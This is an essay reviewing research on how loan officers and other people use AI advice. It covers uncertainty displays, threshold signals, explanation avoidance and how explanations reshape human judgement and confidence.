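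Estimating first also didn't teach people when to trust the model. In that group, those who rated the model as more accurate had seen it perform worse, and how much people relied on it for a given loan was unrelated to how good its forecast was. The car-price participants and the lemonade sellers also gave their own answer before seeing any advice, but some of them still switched from right answers to wrong ones or stopped following a good adviser after a single mistake.

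### Giving people something to check the advice against

People can correct wrong advice only if something they see is different when the advice is wrong. The importance percentages in the 2022 pilot and the labels in the lemonade game were the same or nearly the same for good and bad advice. A predicted profit does change from case to case, but a model that overestimates a borrower's reliability will also overestimate the profit from the loan, which makes a bad loan look more attractive to the lender.

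A feature attribution could be more useful because it names the inputs behind a particular prediction, but a novice may not know how to interpret them. Suppose the explanation shows that a borrower's income of £60,000 greatly lowered the predicted risk. An experienced lender might immediately compare the income with the monthly repayments and see that the borrower is overstretched. A novice sees a high income, finds the explanation reasonable, and accepts the prediction.

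Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, tried to narrow this gap for people choosing peer-to-peer loans with the help of an AI. They gave people knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant. In the invented example, this might be a note that repayments above a certain share of income are a warning sign, whatever the income. The note would help the novice form her own view of the borrower and compare it with the model's advice, but it would contain no information about the model itself.

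*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's thesis on the same approach, reports that adding domain knowledge had benefits including better task performance and better assessment of the AI. This fits the field experiment with loan evaluators, where the algorithm's reasons helped only those who had a detailed file to compare them with. In both cases, the people who benefited had something besides the explanation to help them judge the advice. But expert knowledge can be out of date or wrong, and a bank that gave its staff rules of thumb already built into the model would mostly be encouraging them to agree with the model.

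Matschak and colleagues suggest several further safeguards against over-reliance, but did not test them. Users could be warned that an explanation is only an approximation, reminded that the final decision is theirs, or asked to justify changing their first answer. Asking for a justification seems the most promising, because users would have to point to something about the car or the borrower, whereas they could click past a warning without reading it. But if they had to justify only changes that follow the AI, they might also keep more of their wrong first answers. A fair test would have to count how many correct and how many wrong first answers users kept.

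## Does showing uncertainty help, and how finely should it be shown?

Telling people how sure an AI system is about a particular case seems to help them a little, though some of the gains are barely distinguishable from chance. How much detail to show probably depends on whether people have useful knowledge or judgement to add to the model's. Loan specialists who had nothing useful to add made better decisions when they saw only whether a score was above 50% than when they saw the exact probability. In a fact-checking experiment where people's own judgement did add something, the exact probability worked at least as well as a simpler display.

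### A figure for each case or an overall track record

A track record tells people how often to follow the advice, but not when, whereas a confidence figure can vary from case to case.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. In the study, 272 US adults judged whether each of 40 people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as education and working hours. Lenders also have to judge whether an income is plausible, though this wasn't a lending decision. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

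| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after reading that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with the AI's accuracy overall and for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction, with the AI's confidence in that case | 82.5% |

Showing people the AI's overall track record made them follow it more, but it raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by about the same proportion. The two displays that gave a figure for each case worked better, and people who saw them were on average more accurate than the AI. This was possible because people without AI were right 78% of the time, so they could rely on their own decent judgement when the AI seemed unsure.

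To work out the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a simpler model to predict the main model's errors. The simpler model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed the main model's accuracy for the relevant group. This takes more work than showing the main model's own confidence, and the results give no clear reason to prefer it.

Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight mistakes so that its confidence figures were appropriately low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw a confidence figure for each case followed fewer of the low-confidence mistakes and more of the high-confidence ones. People therefore follow the AI less when the figure is low and more when it is high, even if the figure is misleading, so a lender with an overconfident model could worsen its staff's decisions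 by showing them the figures.

The evidence is thin. Each version had only about 50 participants, and the overall test for differences among the five groups narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so comparisons with it are not fully randomised.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran two larger experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. Only one of their three tasks was about lending, and it used the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 past applicants. The others were about people's earnings and students' grades. In the first experiment, with 445 people, showing a picture of the AI's uncertainty with its prediction made decisions more accurate than showing the prediction alone, averaged over all three tasks. The gain was small and only just statistically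 significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence in their own answers also matched their accuracy better.

The second experiment, with 600 people, compared ways of showing uncertainty. Some people saw a single probability and others a range of probabilities, on either a dial or a dot plot. Neither the extra detail of a range nor the type of display made a measurable difference to accuracy or speed.

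These uncertainty figures were better than most lenders could provide. The researchers made 100 slightly altered copies of each case, recorded how much the prediction varied, and used the known outcomes to check that the resulting figures were a good guide to the AI's mistakes. A lender can't check the figures this way for a new loan, because its outcome isn't known yet. Participants had the same information as the AI, and only 7 of the 148 who saw its uncertainty and 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions outperformed it.

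Neither study combined uncertainty with an explanation of the individual case. Schauer and Schnurr (2025) registered a trial that would combine them, *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*. They planned to have 600 people sort applicants into three credit-score categories. All would see the AI's recommendation, and random groups would also see a SHAP feature attribution, a certainty score or both. The registry entry lists no results, but results could help a bank that already shows reasons decide whether to add a certainty score.

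### How hiding detail can help

A coarsened signal can help people make better decisions, even though it gives them less information. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain this by the fact that people combine information imperfectly. An ideal decision-maker would never do better with less information, because she could always ignore the extra detail.

Suppose a loan officer reads a file and thinks the applicant has a 30% chance of repaying on time. The AI's estimate, which already accounts for everything in the file, is 60%. A bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, so the officer should approve anyone with a chance above 50%. An ideal decision-maker would rely on the AI's estimate and approve the loan, but the officer averages the two figures, gets 45% and declines.

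With her own estimate at 30%, she would decline at any AI score below 70%, so she and the ideal decision-maker disagree about scores between 50% and 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this range a disagreement region.

Now suppose the screen shows her only whether the score is above or below 50%. If scores above 50% average 80%, and she reads "above 50%" as about 80%, she averages that with her own 30%, gets 55% and approves. She now approves at a score of 60% because the
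message groups it with higher scores at which she would have approved anyway. If the screen shows "below 50%", and such scores average 30%, she declines, which is also right. She still gives her own impression too much weight, but this no longer changes her decision.

The same message can also lead to a worse decision. A colleague who puts the applicant's chance at 10% would approve if he saw an exact score of 90% or more. With the message, he averages 10% and 80%, gets 45% and declines, even if the hidden score is 95%. Whether the message helps overall depends on how common these cases are.

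The theory has four main ingredients. The officer's own impression is r and the AI's score is s. The probability of repayment that an ideal Bayesian, who combines all the evidence correctly, would calculate from both is π(r, s). The probability the officer actually believes is π̃(r, s), which may be different. If G is the gain from approving a good loan and L is the loss from approving a bad one, both compared with declining, the ideal rule is:

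approve if π(r, s) × G − (1 − π(r, s)) × L ≥ 0

The officer follows the same rule but uses π̃ instead of π. The disagreement region contains every combination of r and s for which π and π̃ lead to different answers.

Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that the officer's belief rises smoothly with both her own impression and the AI's score, but they allow her to distrust the AI, trust it too much or count the same evidence twice. They show that the exact score is the best display if she makes no mistakes. If she does make mistakes, and the designer knows her impression of each applicant, it is always better to show her only whether the score is above or below a threshold chosen for that case. This second result also requires her belief after seeing "above" or "below" to be a weighted average of what she would have believed at each of the scores that message covers.

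A bank usually doesn't know what its officers think of an applicant before they see the score, so in practice it needs one threshold for everybody.

### Where to put the threshold

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single threshold is approximately the one an ideal decision-maker would use if she saw only the AI's score. If p is the probability of repayment, approving breaks even when p × G = (1 − p) × L. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of repayment, the threshold is therefore:

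threshold = L / (G + L)

The threshold for the probability of repayment is 50% when the gain and loss are equal. A lender that earns £8 on every £100 it lends to people who repay, and loses £50 on every £100 it lends to people who default, should use a threshold of 50/58, or about 86%. This lender would lose £9.40 on average by lending £100 to somebody with a 70% chance of repaying, so a message based on a 50% threshold would encourage its officers to approve loss-making loans.

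The threshold is only approximate because the formula leaves out one effect of moving it. The formula accounts for the changed message about applicants whose scores lie between the old and new thresholds, but not for the change in how seriously officers take every message. "Above 70%" counts more in an applicant's favor than "above 50%", and "below 70%" counts less against them than "below 50%".

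In symbols, r₁ is the lowest impression at which an officer approves after an "above" message, and r₀ is the lowest at which she approves despite a "below" message. She follows the message when her impression lies between them. In the example, r₁ is 20% and r₀ is 70%. The formula gives nearly the best threshold, t, under two conditions:

- *Few officers are on the verge of changing their response.* A small move in the threshold then hardly affects who follows the message. Formally, |r₁′(t)| × g(r₁) and |r₀′(t)| × g(r₀) are both small, where g measures how common each impression is among applicants with that score.
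- *The cases in which officers follow the message are typical.* At the threshold, the average value of approving these applicants is close to the average for all applicants with the same score.

If neither condition is off by more than a small amount ε, the best threshold differs from the formula's by at most a constant times ε. The proof also assumes that the lender's expected payoff varies smoothly with the threshold and has a single peak.

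The first condition seems plausible, since few people would react differently to thresholds of 50% and 52%. The second holds if officers know nothing that the score doesn't reflect. It could fail if they mostly uncover favorable information about applicants. They would then approve the most promising applicants whatever the message said, and the applicants for whom they followed the message would be riskier than their scores suggest.

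This result identifies the best single threshold but doesn't prove that using one is better than showing the exact score or three categories. Dreyfuss and Hoong treat the comparison with the exact score as a question for experiments.

One practical advantage of a threshold over exact probabilities is that the lender needs to get only one point on the scale right. Suppose a model is overconfident, and only 80% of the applicants it scores at 86% repay. With the £8 gain and £50 loss, a lender that approves them loses an average of £3.60 per £100 lent. It could avoid this by setting the threshold at the score where past loans broke even, even if the model's probability at that score was wrong. To show officers exact probabilities, it would have to correct the whole scale.

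### The experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their threshold in October and November 2024. The 149 people who finished were US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice decisions, each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. The applications listed details such as income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores. The AI had been trained on data from 300,000 applicants.

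Each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order. They earned 10 cents for approving a loan that the borrower repaid on time or for declining one that the borrower didn't. Because the rewards were equal, the formula gives a threshold of 50%. The researchers also included thresholds of 30% and 70% to check whether any simple message would be enough.

| What specialists saw with the application | Correct decisions |
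|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |
| *Approving everybody* | *66%* |
| *Following the AI every time* | *82%* |

The 50% threshold led to 6 percentage points more correct decisions than no AI, and 4 points more than the exact probability. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gain runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The gain falls to 2.9 points after adjustment for differences between the applications, but is still statistically significant. Specialists also spent about 3 seconds (7%) less per application with the threshold than with the exact probability.

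The other two thresholds did no better than showing nothing, so simplicity alone didn't help. A bank that labels applicants "high risk" at a convenient round number might get no benefit from its AI, even if the underlying scores are good.

The specialists made mistakes similar to those of the officer in the example. When they saw the exact probability, they gave too much weight to their own reading of the file, even though that reading added nothing to the AI's score. With the 50% threshold, they tended to follow the message when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%. Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants they would otherwise have refused, especially when they were unsure themselves.

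But they would have been right 82% of the time if they had always followed the 50% message. The best display closed only about a third of the gap between their accuracy with the exact probability and the accuracy of the AI alone.

It is also unclear whether the message helped by hiding detail or by marking the break-even point. With equal stakes, "above 50%" is almost a recommendation to approve, and specialists who saw the exact probability got no such prompt. The experiment didn't test a version that showed the exact probability and also marked the 50% line, which could have separated the two explanations. If the benefit came from marking the line, a lender could mark it and still show the exact score to officers who know how to use it.

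Many of the specialists would have chosen a different display. At the end, 69 of the 149 asked for the exact probability, 45 for a yes-or-no message and 35 for no AI. Many also picked an ideal threshold above 50%, although the 70% threshold had given the worst results. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that this reflects the specialists' training, which teaches them to look for clearly good applicants.

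### Fitting the threshold to the person

The 50% threshold helped some people more than others. Compared with no AI, it raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, though the two groups were about equally accurate without AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to men's greater willingness to use AI advice. Less experienced specialists started about 8 points behind their colleagues and made up roughly half of that gap with AI.

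Some people might therefore do better with a different threshold, even though 50% is right on average. The colleague who put the applicant's chance at 10% ignored an "above 50%" message, but he would follow an "above 75%" message if such scores averaged 90%, because the average of 10% and 90% is 50%, just enough to approve. However, good applicants with scores between 50% and 75% would now come with a "below 75%" message.

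Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's past decisions to estimate which threshold would suit them. They had only ten decisions per display, so their statistical model also drew on the decisions of specialists with similar characteristics. They then predicted how everyone would perform on 1,000 other applications. The model kept 55% of specialists at the 50% threshold and moved 30% to the 70% threshold and 15% to the 30% threshold. It predicted that this would raise average accuracy by another 2.5 points.

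This gain is a forecast, and it may be overstated because each person's best option was picked from noisy estimates. The same researchers designed a second experiment to test it, registered in April 2025 as *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025). They planned to recruit 200 to 300 loan staff, give half of them personalised thresholds, and give the rest either the 50% threshold or whichever display had worked best on average in an earlier stage. The experiment was due to finish in June 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

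A bank might hesitate to use personalised thresholds even if they work. Two officers could see different messages about the same applicant, and the model that assigned the thresholds might use the officers' own age or sex.

### When the person has something to add

The case for a single threshold is weaker if officers have private information, such as the soft information that Chen and colleagues found could add value in small-business lending.

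Suppose the stakes are equal, and a lender has 1,000 applicants with a score of 45% and 1,000 with a score of 10%. Some applicants bring a letter, which the AI doesn't see, confirming a better-paid job. In both groups, 30% of those who will repay have such a letter, compared with 10% of those who will default.

| | Score of 45% | Score of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Have a letter and will repay | 135 | 30 |
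| Have a letter and will default | 55 | 90 |
| Chance of repayment with a letter | 71% | 25% |

An officer who sees the exact scores should approve the 190 applicants with letters in the first group and decline the 120 in the second. She would be right about 225 of the 310, or 73%. If the screen shows only "below 50%", she can't tell the groups apart. Her best option is then to approve all 310, and she would be right about the 53% who will repay.

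This calculation assumes that she knows how much weight to give a letter. If she approved everybody with a letter, whatever their score, the exact figures would not help her. Private information is therefore a reason to show exact figures only if people can combine that information sensibly with the score.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing the exact probability worked best in a setting where people did add something to the AI's prediction. Participants recruited online judged whether statements were true or false with the help of an AI. The researchers measured how often people were right at each probability x that the AI displayed, which gives a curve, V(x). The shape of the curve indicates whether to pool two probabilities or show them separately.

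For example, suppose people are right 65% of the time when they see 55%, and 90% of the time when they see 95%. If both figures are equally common, showing them separately gives an average accuracy of 77.5%. Pooling would replace both figures with their average, 75%. This would lower accuracy if people are right 70% of the time when they see 75%, but raise it if they are right 80% of the time. Pooling therefore lowers accuracy when the curve bends upwards (when V is convex), which is the shape Agarwal and colleagues found.

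They ran a second stage to test their predictions. When people had to make every decision, showing the exact probability gave the best results, but a "stoplight" display with only three levels was statistically indistinguishable from it. They had predicted that both designs would do well, and the accuracy of all five designs tested was within 1.6 percentage points of the forecast.

The fact-checkers in this experiment trusted their own judgement too much, as the loan specialists did, so overconfidence alone doesn't justify a single threshold. One obvious difference is that the fact-checkers' judgement added something to the AI's, whereas the loan specialists' did not. Another is that Agarwal and colleagues expressed even the three-level display as probabilities, to avoid any effect of wording, while the loan specialists' message began with "Yes" or "No", which may have made it more persuasive.

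Agarwal and colleagues assume that accuracy depends only on the probability a display conveys, so "80%" and "above 50%, with an average of 80%" should have the same effect. Dreyfuss and Hoong object that this assumption fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence. An officer who sees a weak file can guess that a score "above 50%" is probably nearer 55% than 95%, because the AI has seen the same file. She would therefore infer a lower probability from that message than from a plain "80%".

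Three categories might be a reasonable compromise for a lender. In the example with the letters, adding a second threshold at 30% would put the scores of 45% and 10% in different categories, and the officer could again be right 73% of the time. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated systems already give US mortgage lenders similar categories, such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The experiment with loan specialists didn't test three categories. Dreyfuss and Hoong wrote in July 2025 that they were running further experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as an interview with the applicant.

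The best choice may also change as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. They have since estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best design would leave far fewer decisions to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Fact-checkers would then be in much the same position as the loan specialists. Loan officers who talk to applicants may keep their advantage for longer, because even a better model can't use information it never receives.

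### Why calibrated scores can still mislead

Even careful people can make poor decisions when shown exact, well-calibrated probabilities. These probabilities are right on average across everyone with the same score, but they may be wrong for the narrower group that an officer can identify from private information.

Suppose an officer learns on the phone that a shop is about to lose its biggest customer. The model doesn't have this information, and it scored some shops at 70% because of strong recent sales that came mainly from such a customer.

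| AI score | Shops | Repay | About to lose biggest customer | Of these, repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 20 | 11 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 20 | 6 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but among the 40 shops about to lose their biggest customer, those that score 70% are less likely to repay than those that score 60%. If wrongly approving a loan and wrongly declining one are equally bad, the officer should approve the shops that score 60% and decline those that score 70%. She would then decide correctly on 25 of the 40, compared with 15 if she approved only the higher-scoring shops. She is unlikely to discover this rule herself, because approving the higher-scoring shops seems more natural.

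Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory excludes this possibility, because it assumes that a higher score is always good news, whatever else the officer knows. A single threshold wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 65%, for example, would steer her towards the wrong shops.

People who trust themselves too much also give calibrated scores too little weight. The officer who averaged her own 30% with the AI's 60% would have reached the correct belief of 60% only if the screen had shown 90%. In some experiments, people have decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones. But a bank that exaggerated its scores would misinform its staff, and any officer who believed the 90% would approve too many loans. A single threshold can have some of the same effect without showing staff a false number.

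A lender could address the problem with the shops by asking officers for their own view first and then checking calibration separately for each view. For each score, it would look up how many of the shops that worried the officer had repaid. Officers would then see 55% and 30% for the shops in the table, instead of 60% and 70%, and the natural rule would work again. Asking for an estimate first also slightly improved forecasts in Green and Chen's loan experiment. The main obstacle is that the lender would need many past loans for every combination of score and opinion, and it never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

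## Do people read explanations, and how do these change their own judgement?

Many people don't read explanations when they have a choice. In an experiment on loan decisions, Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, found that about 80% of participants asked for the AI's prediction, but only about 45% asked for the explanation behind it. Explanations can also have lasting effects on the people who do read them, changing their ideas about what makes a borrower reliable and making them less sure of their own judgement.

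### Who asks for the explanation

Chan's participants made decisions with real consequences, because a private US lender let the answers of randomly selected participants determine whether two real borrowers received $10,000 loans. The AI rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the trial's public registration, participants could follow the AI and approve only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* instead describes a single loan to divide between the two. In both accounts, overriding the AI meant treating the borrowers alike.

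Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and to let most of them choose whether to see an explanation. The invitation to see it included a hint that the AI might use financial factors, a hint that it might use demographic ones, or no hint. Participants earned either a fixed bonus of $0.50 or a bonus of $1.00 that was paid only if the loan was repaid, and Chan planned to assign half of them to each kind of pay.

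Chan found that people whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap in avoidance was about 10 points when the invitation drew attention to fairness, and it faded when the invitation presented the explanation as purely financial. It also nearly disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, which was whether their phone numbers were odd or even, according to the registration.

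These last two results make it unlikely that people with repayment bonuses were just saving time, since they could have saved as much by skipping a financial explanation. Chan interprets their behaviour as wilful ignorance. A participant who knows that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman has to choose between fairness and a better chance of a bonus. Without that knowledge, the participant can pursue the bonus and tell themselves that they only followed a risk score.

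This account explains the difference between the two kinds of pay, but not why most participants declined the explanation. About 55% did so, and pay changed that share by only about 9 points, so most of them must have had other reasons. They may have thought the prediction was enough, or wanted to finish quickly.

Other participants did not excuse people for choosing to remain ignorant. In a later part of the experiment, participants could give up a little of their own money to reduce somebody else's bonus. They cut the earnings of people on repayment bonuses who had accepted the biased recommendation by an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the risk rating.

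The participants were online volunteers with a dollar or less at stake, so these effects may differ in size at a bank. A loan officer has more money at stake, but she also has a supervisor who could check whether she opened the explanation. Surveys of what people want can't replace this kind of experiment. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) studied which formats people prefer in settings that included loan applications. Its results can help a lender choose a format, but they can't show whether staff would open an explanation that might cost them a bonus.

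### When the explanation reveals discrimination

Explanations that showed a penalty for race and gender made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers alike. Chan reports this as a relative increase of 40.6%, which implies a rise from roughly 18% to 26%. Changes in the predictions' perceived accuracy do not explain the result, so participants seem to have objected to the penalty itself. But about three-quarters of those who saw the penalty still followed the AI.

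Whether the extra overrides were good decisions depends on the standard used to judge them. The lender from the first section earns £1,000 on a repaid loan and loses £4,000 on a default, so it breaks even at a default risk of 20%. Suppose its model gives an applicant a risk of 23%, and the explanation shows that 5 points of this come from her gender. The officer ignores those 5 points, which leaves a risk of 18%, and approves the loan.

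The explanation looks the same whether or not women with her record really default 23% of the time. If they do, the loan loses £150 on average, and the override is a mistake in terms of profit but correct in terms of equal treatment. If the model learned the penalty from distorted records and her true risk is 18%, the loan earns £100 on average and the override is right by both standards.

A study that scored these decisions only by profit could count the officer's override as a harm caused by transparency. Profit alone would be an odd standard for a US lender, since the law forbids it to count race or sex against an applicant even when doing so would be profitable. It seems better to report profit and the gap between groups separately, so that readers can see how much profit the lender gave up to narrow the gap.

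A lender that corrects the model itself may be able to treat applicants more equally with a fairly small loss of predictive power. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The disparate-impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of everyone else, was only 0.58 for a neural network. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more weight in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. AUC measures how well a model ranks defaulters above people who repay, on a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Even a small loss of AUC can matter to a lender's profits. But a correction of this kind applies to every applicant, whereas Chan's explanations changed the decisions of only a minority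 of the people who used the AI.

Alcarva's simplest model had a ratio of 0.67 even though it did not use sensitive attributes. An explanation of that model would have listed no penalty for ethnicity, because the model treated the group worse through other inputs linked to ethnicity. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) point out that people may find it harder to recognise bias from such a proxy than from the protected feature itself. A loan officer who reads "female: +0.05" can see the problem at once, but to see it in "postcode: +0.05" she would need to know who lives there. Chan's explanations named race and gender outright, so they were probably much better at provoking both avoidance and overrides than the ones most lenders would produce.

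Explaining where a bias came from can even make people more tolerant of it. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which people were less outraged when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. Explaining how the algorithm had learned its bias from historical data made them more forgiving still. They were judging a decision that someone else was responsible for, whereas Chan's participants had to decide what to do. A lender that explains how its model became biased might therefore face less pressure to remove the bias.

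### Failing to see when an explanation would help

People can also turn down an explanation that would earn them money. Chan's second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) with a planned sample of 1,000, did not involve fairness. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label.

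The bidding procedure gave participants a reason to bid honestly. A participant states the most she would pay for an explanation, and the computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the explanation at that price. She could miss a bargain if she bids too low, or pay more than the explanation is worth to her if she bids too high.

Everyone bid twice. Before the second bid, they read a private note saying that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme. The AI didn't have this information, and in its training data such gaps usually meant job loss. The note should have made the explanation more valuable. To illustrate with invented figures, the gap might be the main reason for the high-risk label half the time, and something else, such as missed payments, the other half.

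| Main reason for the label | Chance of default without the note | Chance of default with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | 70% | 20% |
| Something else | 70% | 70% |

Without the note, the participant should predict a default whatever the explanation shows, so the explanation can only satisfy her curiosity. With the note but no explanation, the chance of default averages 45%, so she should predict repayment and will be right 55% of the time. If she also buys the explanation, she can predict repayment when the gap is the cause and a default when it isn't, and she will be right 75% of the time.

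She can see this only if she imagines each explanation she might get and works out what she would do next. Chan calls this contingent reasoning, and most people evidently didn't do it, because their bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Perhaps they felt they now understood the employment gap and needed an explanation less. When a short tutorial took people through the two cases, bids rose by 23.7% instead.

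Some participants could see the explanation only after they had locked in their prediction, when it could no longer improve their accuracy. Comparing their bids with those of the other participants separates curiosity about the explanation from its practical value.

In the field experiment with loan evaluators, explanations helped when the evaluators had a lot of other information about the applicant. If Chan's result applies to professionals, the loan officers who could best use an explanation may be the least inclined to ask for it.

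People who are shown an AI's reasoning without asking for it may not combine it well with what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted hiring decisions from candidates' education and experience, with advice from a language model. For the second half of the task, they also saw a rating of the candidate's personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have. The rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, but by 15.0 to 16.2 points among people who also saw its reasoning.

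Part of that difference may be because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room to improve. But after getting the extra fact, people who saw the reasoning also still agreed with the AI more often than those who did not (about 81% of the time, against 77%), even though they now had more information than the AI. The reasoning could not mention personality fit, because the model had no data on it, whereas the explanation in Chan's task could name the feature that the participant knew something about. An explanation is probably more useful to somebody with private information if it shows what that information bears on.

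### What people carry into later decisions

Reading dozens of explanations may bring a person's own judgement closer to the model's. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz designed an experiment to detect this in *Expl(AI)ned* (2021) and published a fuller version in 2023.

The 607 participants played an investment game. In each round, an investor has 10 units of money and sees ten facts about a borrower, such as their patience, competitiveness, gender and whether they have siblings. The investor can keep the money or lend all of it, ending up with 20 units if the borrower repays and nothing if not. Investing therefore pays off on average if the chance of repayment is above 50%. The borrowers were real people from an earlier study who had already said whether they would repay.

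The game had three main stages:

1. Participants made decisions about ten borrowers without any AI.
2. They made decisions about 20 other borrowers after seeing an AI's prediction of whether each would repay. A randomly chosen 301 participants also saw a LIME explanation, with a green or red bar for each fact showing how strongly it counted for or against the borrower. The other 306 saw only the prediction.
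3. They made decisions about the first ten borrowers again, in a new order and without the AI.

The first and third stages used the same borrowers, so Bauer and colleagues could see whether participants changed how much weight they gave each fact. Participants never found out how any investment turned out, so they could not have learned from results. If the group that saw the bars changed its weighting more than the other group did, the bars caused the difference.

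People changed how they weighed the facts to match the explanations, and some of the change lasted after the AI was gone. But they adjusted their beliefs unevenly, which the researchers interpret as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits what you already believe and discount it when it doesn't. How much people revised their beliefs also depended on how accurate they thought the AI was.

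Methods such as LIME may make selective reading easier, because the same fact can count for one borrower and against another. An investor who already suspects that men don't repay might see a red bar next to "male" for some borrowers and a green one for others. If she remembers mostly the red ones, she will finish the game more convinced, even though the model never treated men as unreliable in general. Bauer and colleagues warn that explanations could reinforce stereotypes, and suggest pairing transparency rules with measures to keep sensitive personal information out of these systems.

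The 2023 version adds a second study with a more realistic task, in which people from the real estate industry estimated apartment prices. The researchers again found that explanations changed how people weighed information, and that people applied the new weights to related decisions. This fits the earlier apartment-price experiments, in which people who had studied a model's formula began to value new apartments as the model did.

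For a lender, this could be a cheap way to train loan officers if the model is good. The AI in the investment game was right about 69.8% of the borrowers, so people could learn from it but could also pick up many of its errors. Loan officers might even keep relying on what they learned after the bank changes the model. If a bank drops an input because it predicted default poorly, officers who spent two years looking at green bars for that input may still give it weight.

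A less directive display might help people make better decisions later. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a chess experiment in which some players received signals that told them what to do, and others received signals that only prompted them to slow down and think. The prompts improved the immediate move less than the direct advice did, but led to stronger play in the moves that followed. A lender could similarly flag a file as unusual without telling the loan officer what to conclude. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would improve the officer's decisions about later borrowers, as the prompts improved later moves within a chess game.

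### Confidence and handing over the decision

Explanations can also affect how good people think they are at the task. In two experiments in *Knowing (not) to know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025), experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. A randomly chosen group first saw explanations of how the AI reached its predictions.

When the explanations showed people that the AI's logic differed from their own, they became less confident, which brought their confidence closer to their actual performance. They then delegated more often and made better choices about when to do so. People who found the AI's logic similar to their own showed no such change.

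Lower confidence helps people who overrate themselves, but it can also discourage those who are doing well. For example, two hypothetical loan officers can hand cases to an AI that is right 80% of the time. Both think they are right 85% of the time, so neither delegates. Explanations then show them that the AI works differently, and their confidence falls to 75%. Both now hand over their cases, which improves decisions only for an officer who was actually right less than 80% of the time.

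| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after delegating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident officer | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Officer who judged herself about right | 88% | 80% | −8 |

The average effect on a bank depends on how many of its officers are like the first and how many are like the second. Von Zahn and colleagues found that delegation became more effective overall, so the gains seem to have outweighed the losses among their experts. But a bank that hired and trained its officers well could have more to lose. Showing each officer how she and the AI had performed on the same past loans would be a more direct way to correct her confidence, and could raise it as well as lower it.

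The finding is hard to reconcile with the mathematical model by Li and colleagues, in which people keep their own view once they learn that the AI used the same facts but interpreted them differently. The difference may depend on what the explanation reveals. The officer has good reason to doubt herself if the AI relied on something she had never thought about, but less reason if it only gave more weight to a job change she had already considered.

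It is also in some tension with the confirmation bias in the investment game, where people tended to discount whatever conflicted with their beliefs. Both could be true of the same person. A loan officer might still believe that shopkeepers are safe borrowers but become less confident in her forecasts, and so delegate more without having learned anything about shopkeepers.

### Choosing when to show explanations, how to present them and how to pay staff

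If a lender leaves explanations one click away, many officers may never see them. Suppose an explanation that reveals a penalty for gender changes the decisions of 7.4% of the people who read it, but only 45% of officers open it. It would then change about 3.3% of decisions, and perhaps fewer, because the officers who don't open it may be the ones whose decisions it would have changed. If the explanation appears on every screen, officers can't use not knowing as an excuse, but the earlier experiments suggest that this also has drawbacks, such as distracting people from the model's mistakes.

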